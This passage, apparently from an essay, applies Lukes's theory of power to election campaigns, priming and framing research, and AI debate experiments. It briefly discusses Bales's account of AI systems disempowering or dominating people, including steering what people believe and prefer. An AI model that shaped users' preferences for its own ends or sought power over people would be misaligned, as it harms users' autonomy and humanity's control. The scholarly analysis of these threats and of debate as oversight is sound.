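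It is even less conclusive when a product may have created the taste. Users who lost GPT-4o demanded it back at once, but a habit can easily last a few days after its cause is gone.

### Real interests, dupes and hidden resistance

Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, objected that claims about real interests are impossible to refute. If a group disagrees with the researcher about what is good for it, the researcher can always blame false consciousness. Raymond Wolfinger pointed out that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, the theory may be wrong or someone may have exercised power over them, and he saw no way to tell which.

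Lukes replied in 1974 that it is up to the person subject to power, not the person who holds it, to identify her real interests by choosing "under conditions of relative autonomy". A researcher can only offer hypotheses that evidence might refute. Lukes's example of such conditions is democratic participation. The example is awkward when candidates shape what voters want, because a vote cast at the end of a campaign can't show what the voter would have wanted without it.

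By 2005 Lukes held that some interests do not depend on anyone's preferences. Health, adequate food, shelter and an unpolluted environment help people live well by almost any standard, and the residents of Gary had an interest of this kind. Other interests consist in leading a life that is actually worthwhile. Lukes accepts that people will go on disagreeing about what that is, and he calls power an "essentially contested" concept. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree, for moral or political reasons, about who has power. A claim of three-dimensional power over the buyer of an assistant would therefore be fairly strong if her new taste for warmth led her to rely on false medical answers, and weak if it only gave her a chattier companion.

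Another complaint is that the theory treats people as dupes, and the theorist as someone who knows their minds better than they do. Lukes answers that everyone is susceptible to wishful thinking, statistical mistakes and the way others frame a question. People can learn to avoid these errors, but whole professions profit from them. He also doesn't think that anyone is completely taken in. He cites W. E. B. Du Bois's account of the "double consciousness" of black Americans, who saw themselves through the eyes of a contemptuous world, and holds that dominated people never fully accept such a view of themselves. This makes the theory less insulting, but it also brings it closer to the view of Bachrach and Baratz, because people who are only half persuaded still have some grievance that a patient researcher ought to be able to find.

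The political scientist James Scott argued that three-dimensional power is rare or doesn't exist. In his view, dominated people always resist, covertly if they can't do so openly. Lukes agrees that covert resistance is common but doubts that it ever fully describes how dominated people respond. Adam Przeworski doubted mass delusion for a different reason. He thought workers consent to capitalism because they gain something from it. Lukes accepts this as a large part of the explanation, but sees no reason why only one explanation should be true.

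Scott's argument seems strongest where open dissent is dangerous. A voter with a secret ballot, or a customer who can switch products in a minute, has little reason to fake consent. If they keep making the same choice, they probably prefer it to the alternatives. The remaining dispute is about where that preference came from, which Scott's argument doesn't settle.

### What Lukes took back

In 2005 Lukes called the definition of power in his earlier essay a mistake. He had defined the exercise of power as affecting people contrary to their interests. He now argued that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use, and that powerful people can also serve the interests of others. The essay had been about domination, one kind of power. He also admitted that he had considered only two parties at a time and had given each a single set of interests, whereas everyone has several, and they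 conflict.

A politician who gets voters to care about a neglected injustice has power over them but does not necessarily dominate them, so a charge of domination requires some test of when influence is legitimate. A buyer who wants both correct answers and pleasant company has conflicting interests before any candidate approaches her, and a candidate can change her choice by appealing to one of those wants over the other.

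Lukes added two more chapters, with empirical cases, in the third edition (2021). His preface to the newest edition, which the magazine Circus Bazaar published, applies the theory to the 2024 American presidential election. He argues that the power that won Donald Trump his votes was three-dimensional in several respects: Trump's supporters appear to consent, they are unaware of or indifferent to the mechanisms that secure their support, and the result harms many of their interests, including social security and public health.

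This argument is incomplete by the standard of the 1974 essay. Lukes describes a mechanism, rhetoric that ignores factual constraints, but offers no evidence of what these voters would have wanted without it. He also quotes the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who hold that party and group loyalties drive most people's votes most of the time. Old loyalties could explain much of the support even if what voters want has not changed recently.

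### Can rivals hold this power together?

In most contests several candidates try to influence the selector at once. Lukes discusses a simple version, in which two people each do enough to change what a third person does. Neither makes a difference to the result, because the other's action would have been enough. He says both have exercised power in an "operative" sense, but not in the "effective" sense, which requires making a difference.

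Suppose three firms, P, Q and R, sell assistants, and buyers compare them on privacy and companionship. P scores 0.3 for privacy and 0.8 for companionship, Q scores 0.2 and 0.9, and R scores 0.9 and 0.5. P and Q both make money from their users' data and advertise companionship. Either campaign alone cuts the weight buyers give privacy from 0.4 to 0.1, and running both cuts it no further.

| Campaigns that run | Weights (privacy, companionship) | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R |
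|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| P's, Q's or both | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Q wins, but R would have won without the campaigns. Q would still have won if only one of the two firms, P or Q, had advertised. Neither campaign was therefore necessary for Q to win, but together they ensured that privacy hardly counted. Judged by their original weights, the buyers are 0.04 worse off. P and Q compete hard for first place, but they share an interest in buyers overlooking privacy. Crenson described the political equivalent, a system that is "pluralistic in its decision-making" but "unified in its non-decision-making".

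Rivals who push in different directions may partly cancel each other out or produce a result that nobody wanted. If two candidates attack each other's honesty until voters distrust both and stay at home, both have changed the voters without getting what they wanted. In Lukes's terms, their power was effective but not successful, since success requires that people comply with the powerful party's wishes.

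Whether P and Q hold power as a group depends on what they could have done. Lukes attributes power only to agents, whether individuals or groups, and a group exercises power only if its members could have organised to act differently. His example is a city where many people can't find decent, affordable housing. If this results from uncoordinated choices by renters, buyers, lenders and planners, the problem is structural. But officials or firms who could make a difference, and don't, are powerful and partly responsible. Two firms could agree to tell buyers about privacy, just as two parties could agree to debate a subject both find inconvenient. Hundreds of small sellers could hardly reach such an agreement, so a regulator that could step in would be a more plausible holder of power than the sellers.

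East Chicago's steel companies presumably all disliked the cost of cleaner air, yet the city acted 13 years before Gary did. Several companies may find it harder than one to keep a subject from being discussed. But East Chicago also lacked a strong party organisation, which could also explain the difference.

Lukes doesn't think power requires intent, since pollsters can influence elections without meaning to. But he does require that the powerful could have foreseen the consequences. A drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug has exercised power over its customers if it could have found out about the danger, whereas cigarette companies had no such power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. By this test, a firm that could measure how its assistant changes users' wants but chooses not to can't use ignorance as an excuse.

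In the preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes declines to attribute this kind of power to machines or algorithms. On this view, an AI assistant's influence would be the power of the people who make or run it. This leaves open how to treat systems that pursue their own goals.

### Losing the vote and losing the reasons

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways such systems might disempower people. Domination means the systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build flourishing lives. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation.

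Bales also mentions, in a note that draws on Lukes, that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. In an election, a citizen whom the state bars from voting loses her influence on the result, even if her political opinions are entirely her own. If she can vote but her reasons come from a campaign, her vote still counts as much as anyone else's. Her loss, if there is one, is that she didn't form those reasons herself, and protecting her right to vote wouldn't remedy that.

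Lukes holds that a person's freedom depends partly on whether her preferences are her own and whether she is the author of how her life goes. Being an author in this sense can't require inventing one's values from nothing, since nobody does that, and Lukes allows that an author may willingly follow a tradition. Presumably she may also learn from a candidate.

Whether a candidate who supplies a selector's reasons dominates her depends on what counts as domination. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who has power over the players with their consent and uses it to help them. On one view, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. On a less strict view, it is not domination if the person actually benefits. Candidates want to win, so on the stricter view almost any candidate who changes what selectors want dominates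 them, including the politician who made voters care about an injustice. Bales favours the stricter view, but adds that benefits can outweigh the harm of domination.

Domination also requires somebody who dominates, and a contest may not have such a person. Bales notes that many AI systems with limited goals might together disempower people without any of them aiming to, a possibility he leaves for other work. Lukes would call this power only if somebody could have foreseen and prevented the result. Even if nobody could, selectors may end up with criteria that no candidate chose and that they would not have chosen themselves.

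## Do human candidates change the standards voters apply?

Campaign memoranda, polls and speeches, along with decades of interviews with voters before and after elections, leave little doubt that candidates try to change how voters judge them. Political scientists disagree about how often they succeed, and about whether much of what used to be called priming is something else.

### Kennedy's polls and Nixon's memoranda

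Jacobs and Shapiro (1994), in *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, found that John F. Kennedy's policy positions during his 1960 presidential campaign were related to the results of his private polls of public opinion. Archives and interviews suggested that he deliberately used popular issues to shape the standards by which voters evaluated him as a person, rather than to win over voters who would compare policies and pick the one that served them best. The relationship between polls and positions would not show this by itself, because it could also arise if a candidate simply found out what people wanted and offered it.

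Through priming, a campaign can promote the candidate's image by talking about issues, although observers had usually assumed that it must choose between the two. A candidate who talks every day about old people's medical bills tells voters what he would do about the bills, and also makes voters more likely to ask which candidate cares about people like them. Kennedy was a 43-year-old senator running against the sitting vice-president, so he had reason to prefer that question to one about experience.

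This is better evidence of what Kennedy intended than of what he achieved. The case is also mixed for anyone worried about control, because voters had some influence on the policies through the polls, while the campaign tried to influence the standard for judging Kennedy himself.

Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign left similar records, including internal memoranda and private polls, which Druckman, Jacobs and Ostermeier (2004) studied in *Candidate Strategies to Prime Issues and Image*. They extended the theory to show that candidates can prime personal traits as well as policy issues, and that political conditions affect which of these a campaign tries to prime. Memoranda are useful because advisers write them before anyone knows whether a strategy will work, and have less reason to disguise its purpose than they would in public.

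Presidents can also try to influence the standard between elections. Holmes and Druckman (2004), in *Does Presidential Rhetoric Matter?*, examined George W. Bush's 2002 State of the Union address, given less than five months after the attacks of 11 September. They combined a content analysis of the speech with a laboratory experiment and a nationally representative survey. They concluded that a president can considerably affect how well people rate him by priming the standards they use. If he does, approval ratings become a less reliable guide to how well he is doing.

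Talking about an issue more does not always make voters give it more weight, however. Malhotra and Krosnick (2007), in *Retrospective and Prospective Performance Assessments during the 2004 Election Campaign*, found no consistent support for a simple view of priming, often called the dosage hypothesis, in which an issue's weight rises with the amount of news coverage it gets. They concluded that researchers need to specify much more precisely when priming occurs.

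### An experiment with an incumbent and a challenger

An incumbent in an American congressional election has an advantage of nearly 8 percent of the vote just from holding the seat. Druckman, Kifer and Parkin (2017), in *Electoral Campaigns and the Incumbency Advantage*, asked whether the way candidates campaign contributes to this advantage.

Incumbents can safely campaign on their experience, their ties to the district and what they have done for it. Challengers can rarely match them on these topics, so they have to get voters to consider something else, such as policy or character, where either candidate might have the advantage. Druckman and colleagues coded 369 websites from the 2010 congressional campaigns and found the expected pattern. With other characteristics held at their averages, an incumbent's site listed 6.7 things the candidate had done for the district, compared with 2.3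 on a challenger's. Incumbents were also more likely to mention their local roots (60 percent against 41), and less likely to attack their opponent (62 percent against 98) or make a statement about leadership (34 percent against 56). The two groups differed much less in how many clear positions they took on issues (11.7 for incumbents and 13.7 for challengers).

The experiment used a real contest in Illinois between the Democratic incumbent, Jan Schakowsky, and the Republican Joel Pollak. In the summer of 2010, before the campaign had properly started, the researchers recruited 395 people who could vote in the district. A professional designer used accurate material to build two websites for each candidate. One, the record site, emphasised the candidate's ties to the district and help given to it. The other, the issues site, attacked the opponent, took three clear policy positions instead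 of one, and described the candidate's honesty, empathy and leadership. Participants had 20 minutes to look at one randomly chosen site for each candidate. A smaller control group looked at websites unrelated to the campaign.

Afterwards, participants gave their vote preference on a scale from 1 (definitely Pollak) to 7 (definitely Schakowsky). They also compared the candidates on experience and local service, on character, and on closeness to their own views on 13 issues. Druckman and colleagues then estimated how much vote preference changed with each one-point difference in these ratings. These estimates serve as the weights in the scoring model, although they don't add up to 1. Because the ratings use different scales, comparing the numbers down each column makes more sense than comparing them across a row.

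| What participants saw | Weight on experience and local service | Weight on character | Weight on issues | Average vote preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign material | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 5.13 |
| Record sites for both | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 4.91 |
| Issues site for Pollak only | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 5.04 |
| Issues site for Schakowsky only | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 5.02 |
| Issues sites for both | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 4.98 |

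Issues and character carried statistically significant weight only when Schakowsky, the incumbent, campaigned on them, not when Pollak alone did. Druckman and colleagues suggest that voters rely on what they already know about an incumbent unless the race looks close, and that an incumbent who campaigns on issues makes it look close. Participants who saw Schakowsky's issues site did expect a closer election, rating its closeness at an average of 3.90 out of 7, against 3.22 in the other groups. Pollak's choice of site made no such difference.

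The control group, which saw no campaign, gave experience and local service more weight than any other group did. Schakowsky's record site therefore left in place voters' existing emphasis on experience, which suited her. U.S. Steel's silence about pollution in Gary worked in much the same way, since those who benefit from the existing agenda often don't need to do much.

### Different standards, the same verdict

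Average vote preference hardly moved, and none of the differences between groups was significant. Schakowsky's issues site led participants to judge her by character, but it also improved their view of her character. Pollak's issues site presented his Republican positions to a strongly Democratic district. When Schakowsky used her issues site, his issues site led participants to place themselves further on her side, by an average of 1.02 points instead of 0.36.

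The weights would have mattered more if Pollak had been more persuasive. Druckman and colleagues calculated what would happen if he moved opinion of both character and issues by one standard deviation in his favour, which would be a remarkable achievement. If he alone campaigned on issues, the average vote preference would fall from 5.05 to 4.52, and Schakowsky would still be ahead. If both did, it would fall from 4.92 to 3.14, below the midpoint of 4, and Pollak would be ahead. The weights in the table imply a smaller fall, to about 3.6, but Pollak would still lead. An incumbent who keeps to her record can protect herself from arguments she might otherwise lose.

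The experiment was limited to one race in one lopsided district. Seventy percent of the participants leaned Democratic, and more than half were under 25. Each set of weights comes from between 37 and 84 people. When the researchers pooled the groups, the shift from experience to issues was clearly significant, but the shift towards character was significant only at the 10 percent level. Schakowsky won the real election by 66 percent to 31, so a small change in voters' standards could not have decided the result.

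### When the last winner runs again

An advantage in setting the standard matters more when the same contest is repeated. Suppose two newcomers run for a seat and one wins narrowly, perhaps by luck. After a term in office, she scores 0.9 for experience and 0.5 for how well her policies fit what voters want. A new challenger scores 0.2 and 0.7. If voters give experience a weight of 0.4 and policy a weight of 0.6, the incumbent gets 0.66 and the challenger gets 0.50. The challenger can win only if the weight on experience falls below about 0.22, and in the Illinois experiment only the incumbent's choice of campaign lowered that weight sharply.

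Voters may be right to value experience, since officeholders may get better at the job. But anyone who wins an election gains some experience, becomes familiar to voters and gets opportunities to do things for the district. A standard that almost every incumbent meets does little to separate good incumbents from bad ones. Fearon argued that elections control politicians mainly by selecting good types. This kind of standard makes that selection worse.

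Druckman and colleagues raise the possibility that strong challengers decide not to run because they expect to lose this kind of campaign. Voters would then have worse candidates to choose from, even though no one had been barred from running. The activities that produce the advantage, such as helping constituents, individually look harmless or even admirable.

### A change of weights or a change of opinions?

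The political scientist Gabriel Lenz challenged the standard evidence for priming. Researchers had typically interviewed voters at different points in a campaign and measured how closely their opinions on an issue matched their choice of candidate. If the match got closer after the campaign took up the issue, they concluded that voters were giving the issue more weight. But the match also gets closer if voters keep their candidate and change their opinion to fit the candidate's.

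Take 200 voters, half of whom support candidate X and half candidate Y. In September, 50 people in each camp favour a new tax, so opinions about the tax have nothing to do with the vote. X then campaigns for the tax and Y campaigns against it. In November, 70 of the 100 people who favour the tax support X. Two quite different things could have happened:

- **Priming.** Nobody changed their mind about the tax, but it became more important to them. Twenty of Y's supporters who favoured it moved to X, and 20 of X's supporters who opposed it moved to Y.
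- **Adoption.** Nobody changed candidate. Twenty of X's supporters who had opposed the tax came to favour it, and 20 of Y's supporters who had favoured it came to oppose it.

A panel study can distinguish these possibilities, unlike a survey of different people each month, because it interviews the same people more than once and so shows how their September opinions relate to their November votes.

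| | Of 100 people who favour the tax in November, how many support X in November? | Of 100 people who favoured the tax in September, how many support X in November? |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | 70 | 70 |
| Adoption | 70 | 50 |

Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, used panel data to reanalyse four cases in which researchers had reported priming, and found little evidence of it in any. Instead, when a campaign or the news media drew attention to an issue, some people learned where the parties or candidates stood on it. Those people then often adopted the position of the party or candidate they already preferred.

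This is a problem for the Illinois experiment too. Participants rated the candidates only once, after seeing the websites, and some may have chosen a candidate first and then adjusted their ratings to match. Druckman and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on whether the process was priming or learning. They point out that either way, the connection between issues and votes depended on what the incumbent did. That is a fair defence of their claim about campaigns, but it leaves open whether the numbers in the table are really weights.

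### Voters who adopt their candidate's positions

Lenz's result is reassuring in one respect, because if voters mostly keep the weights they had, a candidate can't win just by changing the subject. Some people had taken research on priming to mean that campaigns and the media can manipulate voters by choosing what to talk about.

Voters can control politicians through elections only if candidates lose support for taking unpopular positions. Suppose a voter's position on an issue is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her preferred candidate's is 0.8. If fit is 1 minus the distance between them, the candidate scores 0.5. If she then adopts his position, he scores 1. With a weight of 0.4 on this issue, his total rises by 0.20, although neither his position nor the weight she gives the issue has changed. If enough of his supporters do the same, he can choose his position more or less freely.

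A voter who has only been primed still has her own opinion of the tax. Once the campaign is over and her attention returns to other things, she can notice that she voted for someone she disagrees with on most subjects. If she has instead adopted the candidate's position, there is no disagreement for her to notice. In the scoring model, adoption is a preference shift because it changes what counts as a good score and leaves the weights alone. It is closer than priming to what Lukes described, although he would also ask whether the new position conflicts with the voter's real interests.

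Voters who adopt a candidate's position already support him, so adoption doesn't directly win him anyone new. They presumably chose him for other reasons, such as his party or his record, and voters can still control politicians through those. Someone with little time for politics may also reasonably adopt the positions of a party that has usually been right by her standards. The winner can then learn from her vote that she trusts the party, but hardly anything about whether she wanted the policy.

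### Voters who had not made up their minds

Lenz's analyses leave out many of the people most likely to respond to priming. Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, pointed out that they are largely limited to respondents who reported a vote or an intention to vote for a major party in every interview. Matthews put the excluded respondents back and found clear evidence of issue priming, using data from six national elections.

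In the tax example, priming required 40 people to switch candidates. Few committed supporters will switch over a single issue. Someone who was undecided or had planned to stay home only has to settle on a candidate. So Lenz could be right about committed voters and Matthews about the rest, who may decide a close election.

Bartels's *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns* offers another test that takes Lenz's criticism into account. It uses surveys of 6,926 people who voted for a major-party candidate in the six American presidential elections from 1980 to 2000. Each was interviewed before and after the election, and some were undecided at the first interview. Bartels compared how strongly people's attitudes around Labor Day, in early September, predicted their voting intentions at the time with how strongly those attitudes predicted their eventual votes. If people later changed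 their opinions to suit their candidate, the change could not affect the answers they had given in September.

On average, the weight on party loyalty rose by 17 percent over the campaign, the weight on the candidates' images by 26 percent, and the weight on issues by 107 percent. The estimated rise of 17 percent for the state of the economy was not statistically significant. The changes varied a lot between elections. The rise for issues was a little under 40 percent without the 1988 election, and the rise for the economy would have been almost 90 percent without the 2000 election, in which the economy seemed to become less important.

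Some of this may not be priming. Bartels used a probit model, which measures the influence of each attitude relative to the part of the choice that the model can't explain. If people's actual votes are less erratic than their intentions in September, every weight will appear to rise. That could account for increases of around 20 percent, but it would less easily explain a doubling of the weight on issues alone.

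Michael Tesler's *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2015) suggests how both sides could be right. It argues that campaigns prime attitudes that people hold firmly and change those they hold loosely. A voter with settled views on religion or race would keep them and might give them more weight, while a voter who had thought little about a pension reform would adopt her party's view of it. If so, a candidate has some influence over both kinds of attitude but needs different methods for each.

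### How many votes do campaigns move?

Campaigns move few votes. By the early 1990s, political scientists could use events before Labor Day to predict the result of a presidential election to within a few percentage points. Bartels estimated that priming changed the incumbent party's share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on average, depending on the consideration primed. The largest effect he estimated was in 1980, when voters gave more weight to a bad economy and Jimmy Carter lost about 3.3 points. In 1996, Bill Clinton lost about 2.2 points, mostly because more voters judged him by his morality. By Bartels's estimates, neither effect changed who won.

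Bartels also measured persuasion, or changes in the average opinion of the candidates, the issues or the economy. Changes in the candidates' images moved the vote by 2 points on average, changes in views on issues by 0.7, and changes in views of the economy by 0.3. The largest single effect was a 3.7-point gain for George H. W. Bush in 1988, as his image improved and that of his opponent, Michael Dukakis, got worse.

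Field experiments suggest that individual campaign activities do even less. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which draws on 49 such experiments, puts the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. Contact long before an election sometimes had an effect, but it faded. These experiments mostly measure the effect of one side doing a little more in an election already full of campaigning, so they can't show what would happen if one side stopped altogether. Bartels makes a similar point about his own subject, where two good campaigns with similar resources may cancel each other out.

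Small effects on votes are good evidence that candidates can't easily win by changing voters' standards, but much weaker evidence that the standards stay the same. In Bartels's data, the weight on issues doubled but the vote moved by only about half a point, because opinion on the issues was fairly evenly divided. Raising the weight on a consideration helps a candidate only if most voters already think he is better on it. In the Illinois experiment, participants who saw only Schakowsky's issues site gave issues five times as much weight as those who saw two record sites, but the two groups preferred her almost equally.

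A change in voters' standards can matter even if the vote totals stay the same. A politician who wins because voters agree with her on the issues has to worry about those issues in the next election, while one who wins on experience has less reason to.

Small effects can also decide close elections. Many people thought Al Gore should have talked more about the strong economy in 2000. Bartels calculated that Gore would have gained less than one percentage point if the economy had counted as much that year as in the previous five elections. He reasonably calls that modest, but Gore lost the presidency by 537 votes in Florida.

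All these measurements come from the last stage of a long process. Bartels found that party loyalty influenced voters' opinions of the candidates, the issues and the economy about as strongly on Labor Day as on Election Day, so the autumn campaign hardly brought those opinions further into line with party loyalty, although he had expected it to. By the time researchers start to measure a campaign, an incumbent has had at least one full term to become the candidate voters know.

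## Do rival persuaders cancel each other out?

Researchers can hardly tell from election surveys whether two campaigns cancel each other out or have no effect, because most voters hear both sides. An experimenter can tell the difference by having some people hear only one side.

### Open space against economic costs

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested this with adults and college students on two issues: a proposal to manage urban growth, and whether an extremist group should have the right to hold a rally. Some participants read an argument for one side, others read arguments for both, and a control group read none. When participants read both sides, the sides were sometimes evenly matched. In other cases, a strong argument was paired with a weak one, or one side's argument appeared twice.

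The researchers had sorted the arguments by asking other people beforehand how persuasive they found each one. For the growth proposal, a strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and a weak one was that it would build closer communities. A strong argument against was its economic costs, and a weak one was that voters lack the expertise to decide on land use. In the dispute over the rally, one side appealed to free speech and the other to public safety.

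A strong argument on its own moved opinion towards its side, while a weak one did little. When participants read strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out and opinion stayed close to the control group's. But a strong argument generally beat an opposing weak one, even when participants read the weak one twice. This is probably because a second reading gives people no new reason, whereas hearing the other side prompts them to ask how good each reason is.

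A "strong" argument here is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is true. Economic cost could be a strong argument against a growth plan that in fact cost nothing. An argument may be strong because it is sound, or because it appeals to a fear or a familiar value. If the accurate argument in a dispute is dull and the misleading one is vivid, an open contest may well favour the misleading one.

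Two equally effective campaigns can still change how someone votes. Suppose a voter judges a growth limit on three things. She thinks it is good for open space (+0.9), bad for the local economy (−0.7) and bad for rents (−0.5), and she weights these 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The total is 0.27 − 0.21 − 0.20 = −0.14, so she opposes the limit. One campaign then talks only about open space and the other only about the economy, until her weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The total becomes 0.405 − 0.315 − 0.05 = 0.04, so she supports it. Each campaign raised the weight of its own issue by 0.15, and together they cut the weight of rents from 0.4 to 0.1. Chong and Druckman's balanced groups stayed near the control group on average, so no effect this large seems to have occurred in their study.

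Real campaigns are often unbalanced. In a 2003 working paper on ballot measures about growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona, Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias observe that the public sometimes hears mainly one perspective. Even in competitive campaigns, they argue, framing can still shift opinion if the adversaries have unequal organisations and resources. Such inequality can matter even though repeating a message to the same person has little effect, because money can determine whether she hears the other side at all, and it pays for the research that finds the strong argument.

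### Arguments that arrive weeks apart

Voters rarely hear both sides at the same time. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same two researchers gave people competing messages either together or separated by days or weeks. The messages neutralised each other when people received them together, as before, but when they were separated, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

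Suppose one message raises support by 10 points, an opposing message lowers it by 10, and half of each effect fades within three weeks. The messages cancel out if people hear them together. But if people hear the second message three weeks after the first, only 5 points of the first effect remain, so support ends up 5 points below where it started and the side that spoke last has the advantage.

People who thought carefully about the first message showed the opposite pattern. They formed a stable opinion and gave less weight to what came later. In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman found that a reply that works on people with weak opinions often fails with people who hold strong ones, and may backfire. A good argument may therefore no longer help a rival who waits until the selector has made up her mind.

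In most such experiments, the researchers decide what participants read. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012), a study of opinions on health care that ran over several weeks, let some participants choose for themselves. These participants held on to the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. Repeating the first frame several times had a similar effect. Repetition adds little when people read both arguments together, but it can matter a good deal if it makes an opinion firm before they read the opposing argument.

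People who can choose their information need not listen to a persuader's rival, which is a serious problem for the idea that rivals keep each other in check. This choice also gives an advantage to whoever reaches them first, which in an election is often the incumbent.

Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, But Limited* (2022), a meta-analysis (statistical summary) of studies of political framing, finds that a frame shifts attitudes by an average of 0.18 standard deviations (d = 0.18) when a competing frame is present. If the public were evenly divided on a policy and opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of this size would raise support from 50 to about 57 percent, enough to decide many referendums. The effect of a real campaign is probably smaller, because experiments usually measure opinion just after people have read a message with some care.

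### Two AI systems and one judge

Debate between AI systems is designed to create something like the balanced condition. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, competition favours the truth, whereas competition between human frames favoured only what people found persuasive.

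Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, who each made one judgment. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. In a pair about supersonic passenger aircraft, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it dealt only with exploratory research. Someone who believes that such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement. About half the judges started with the correct general belief about their topic and half with the false one.

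Each judge chose a statement, gave a confidence rating, read a debate and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, to keep the judges' attention. The copies wrote simultaneously in each round, so neither saw the other's latest argument. In a comparison condition, known in the field as consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

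With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single advocate, it went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent, a change well within what chance would produce. The improvement with debate was statistically significant but is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started almost 10 points below the single-advocate group, so some of its gain may only have been a return to a normal level. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, the number of right answers would be at least as far from half as 53 is about one time in six.

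Two other groups also read debates before moving on to a discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all three groups, 48.5 percent of judges were right before the debate and 58.6 percent afterwards, so a gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than 16. That is still a substantial improvement from reading at most 600 words of argument.

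Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. After reading the debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, a judge might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. In this condition, 58.4 percent of judges chose correctly. That was not significantly better than chance, but it is encouraging that the figure was almost the same as when the final question matched the debate.

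### What a second adviser protects against

In an earlier experiment, the judges started with much stronger opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them during three rounds. Most judges took part several times, giving 448 sessions with debate and 448 with a single adviser.

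Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. Among judges who held mainstream views, a judge who had been right ended up wrong in 22.9 percent of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6 percent with debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, by 7.0 points with debate and 5.0 with a single adviser, and the difference between their final scores was not significant. This is fairly good evidence that debate protects people from losing a correct belief, but weaker evidence that it helps more than a single adviser when people start out distrusting the scientific consensus.

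The single adviser had large effects in opposite directions, but they cancelled out in the average because the researchers had it argue for the truth about half the time. Splitting the sessions by what the adviser argued shows these effects.

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single adviser arguing for the true answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| A single adviser arguing for the false answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
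| A debate between the two answers | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |

A single adviser arguing for the truth left people much better informed than a debate did. On these figures, judges would do better with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70 percent of the time. When not instructed to hold a particular belief, the language models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges chose the true statement in 72 to 93 percent of cases before reading any argument. So on factual questions, an honest model would often be a better adviser than two debating models, one of which must defend a falsehood.

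A judge who hears both sides of a debate loses some of the benefit of a truthful adviser but avoids most of the harm of a misleading one, without needing to know which kind she would otherwise have had. This trade-off is worthwhile when she has reason to doubt the adviser's motives, as a selector does when a candidate wants to be chosen.

Debate also left people with a better sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed 50 percent confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than if they had always claimed 50 percent.

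### Panels of judges

Elections and juries combine many judgments, and a panel may correct its members' individual mistakes. Carro and colleagues examined this by grouping their human judges into panels and counting votes. The share of panels with a correct majority rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the share rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people.

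The arithmetic of majorities explains much of this. If three judges make independent errors, their majority is right about 62 percent of the time when each judge is right 58 percent of the time, but only about 38 percent of the time when each is right 42 percent of the time. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have, and it helps here because debate had first made the typical judge more likely to be right than wrong. Weighting by confidence helped because confident judges were right more often. After a debate, 74 percent of judgments made with at least 75 percent confidence were correct, compared with 61 percent of all judgments.

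Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy in groups of two to four people, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. In another condition, a person deliberated with two AI models, each defending one of the statements, and accuracy rose only from 54.3 to 57.1 percent.

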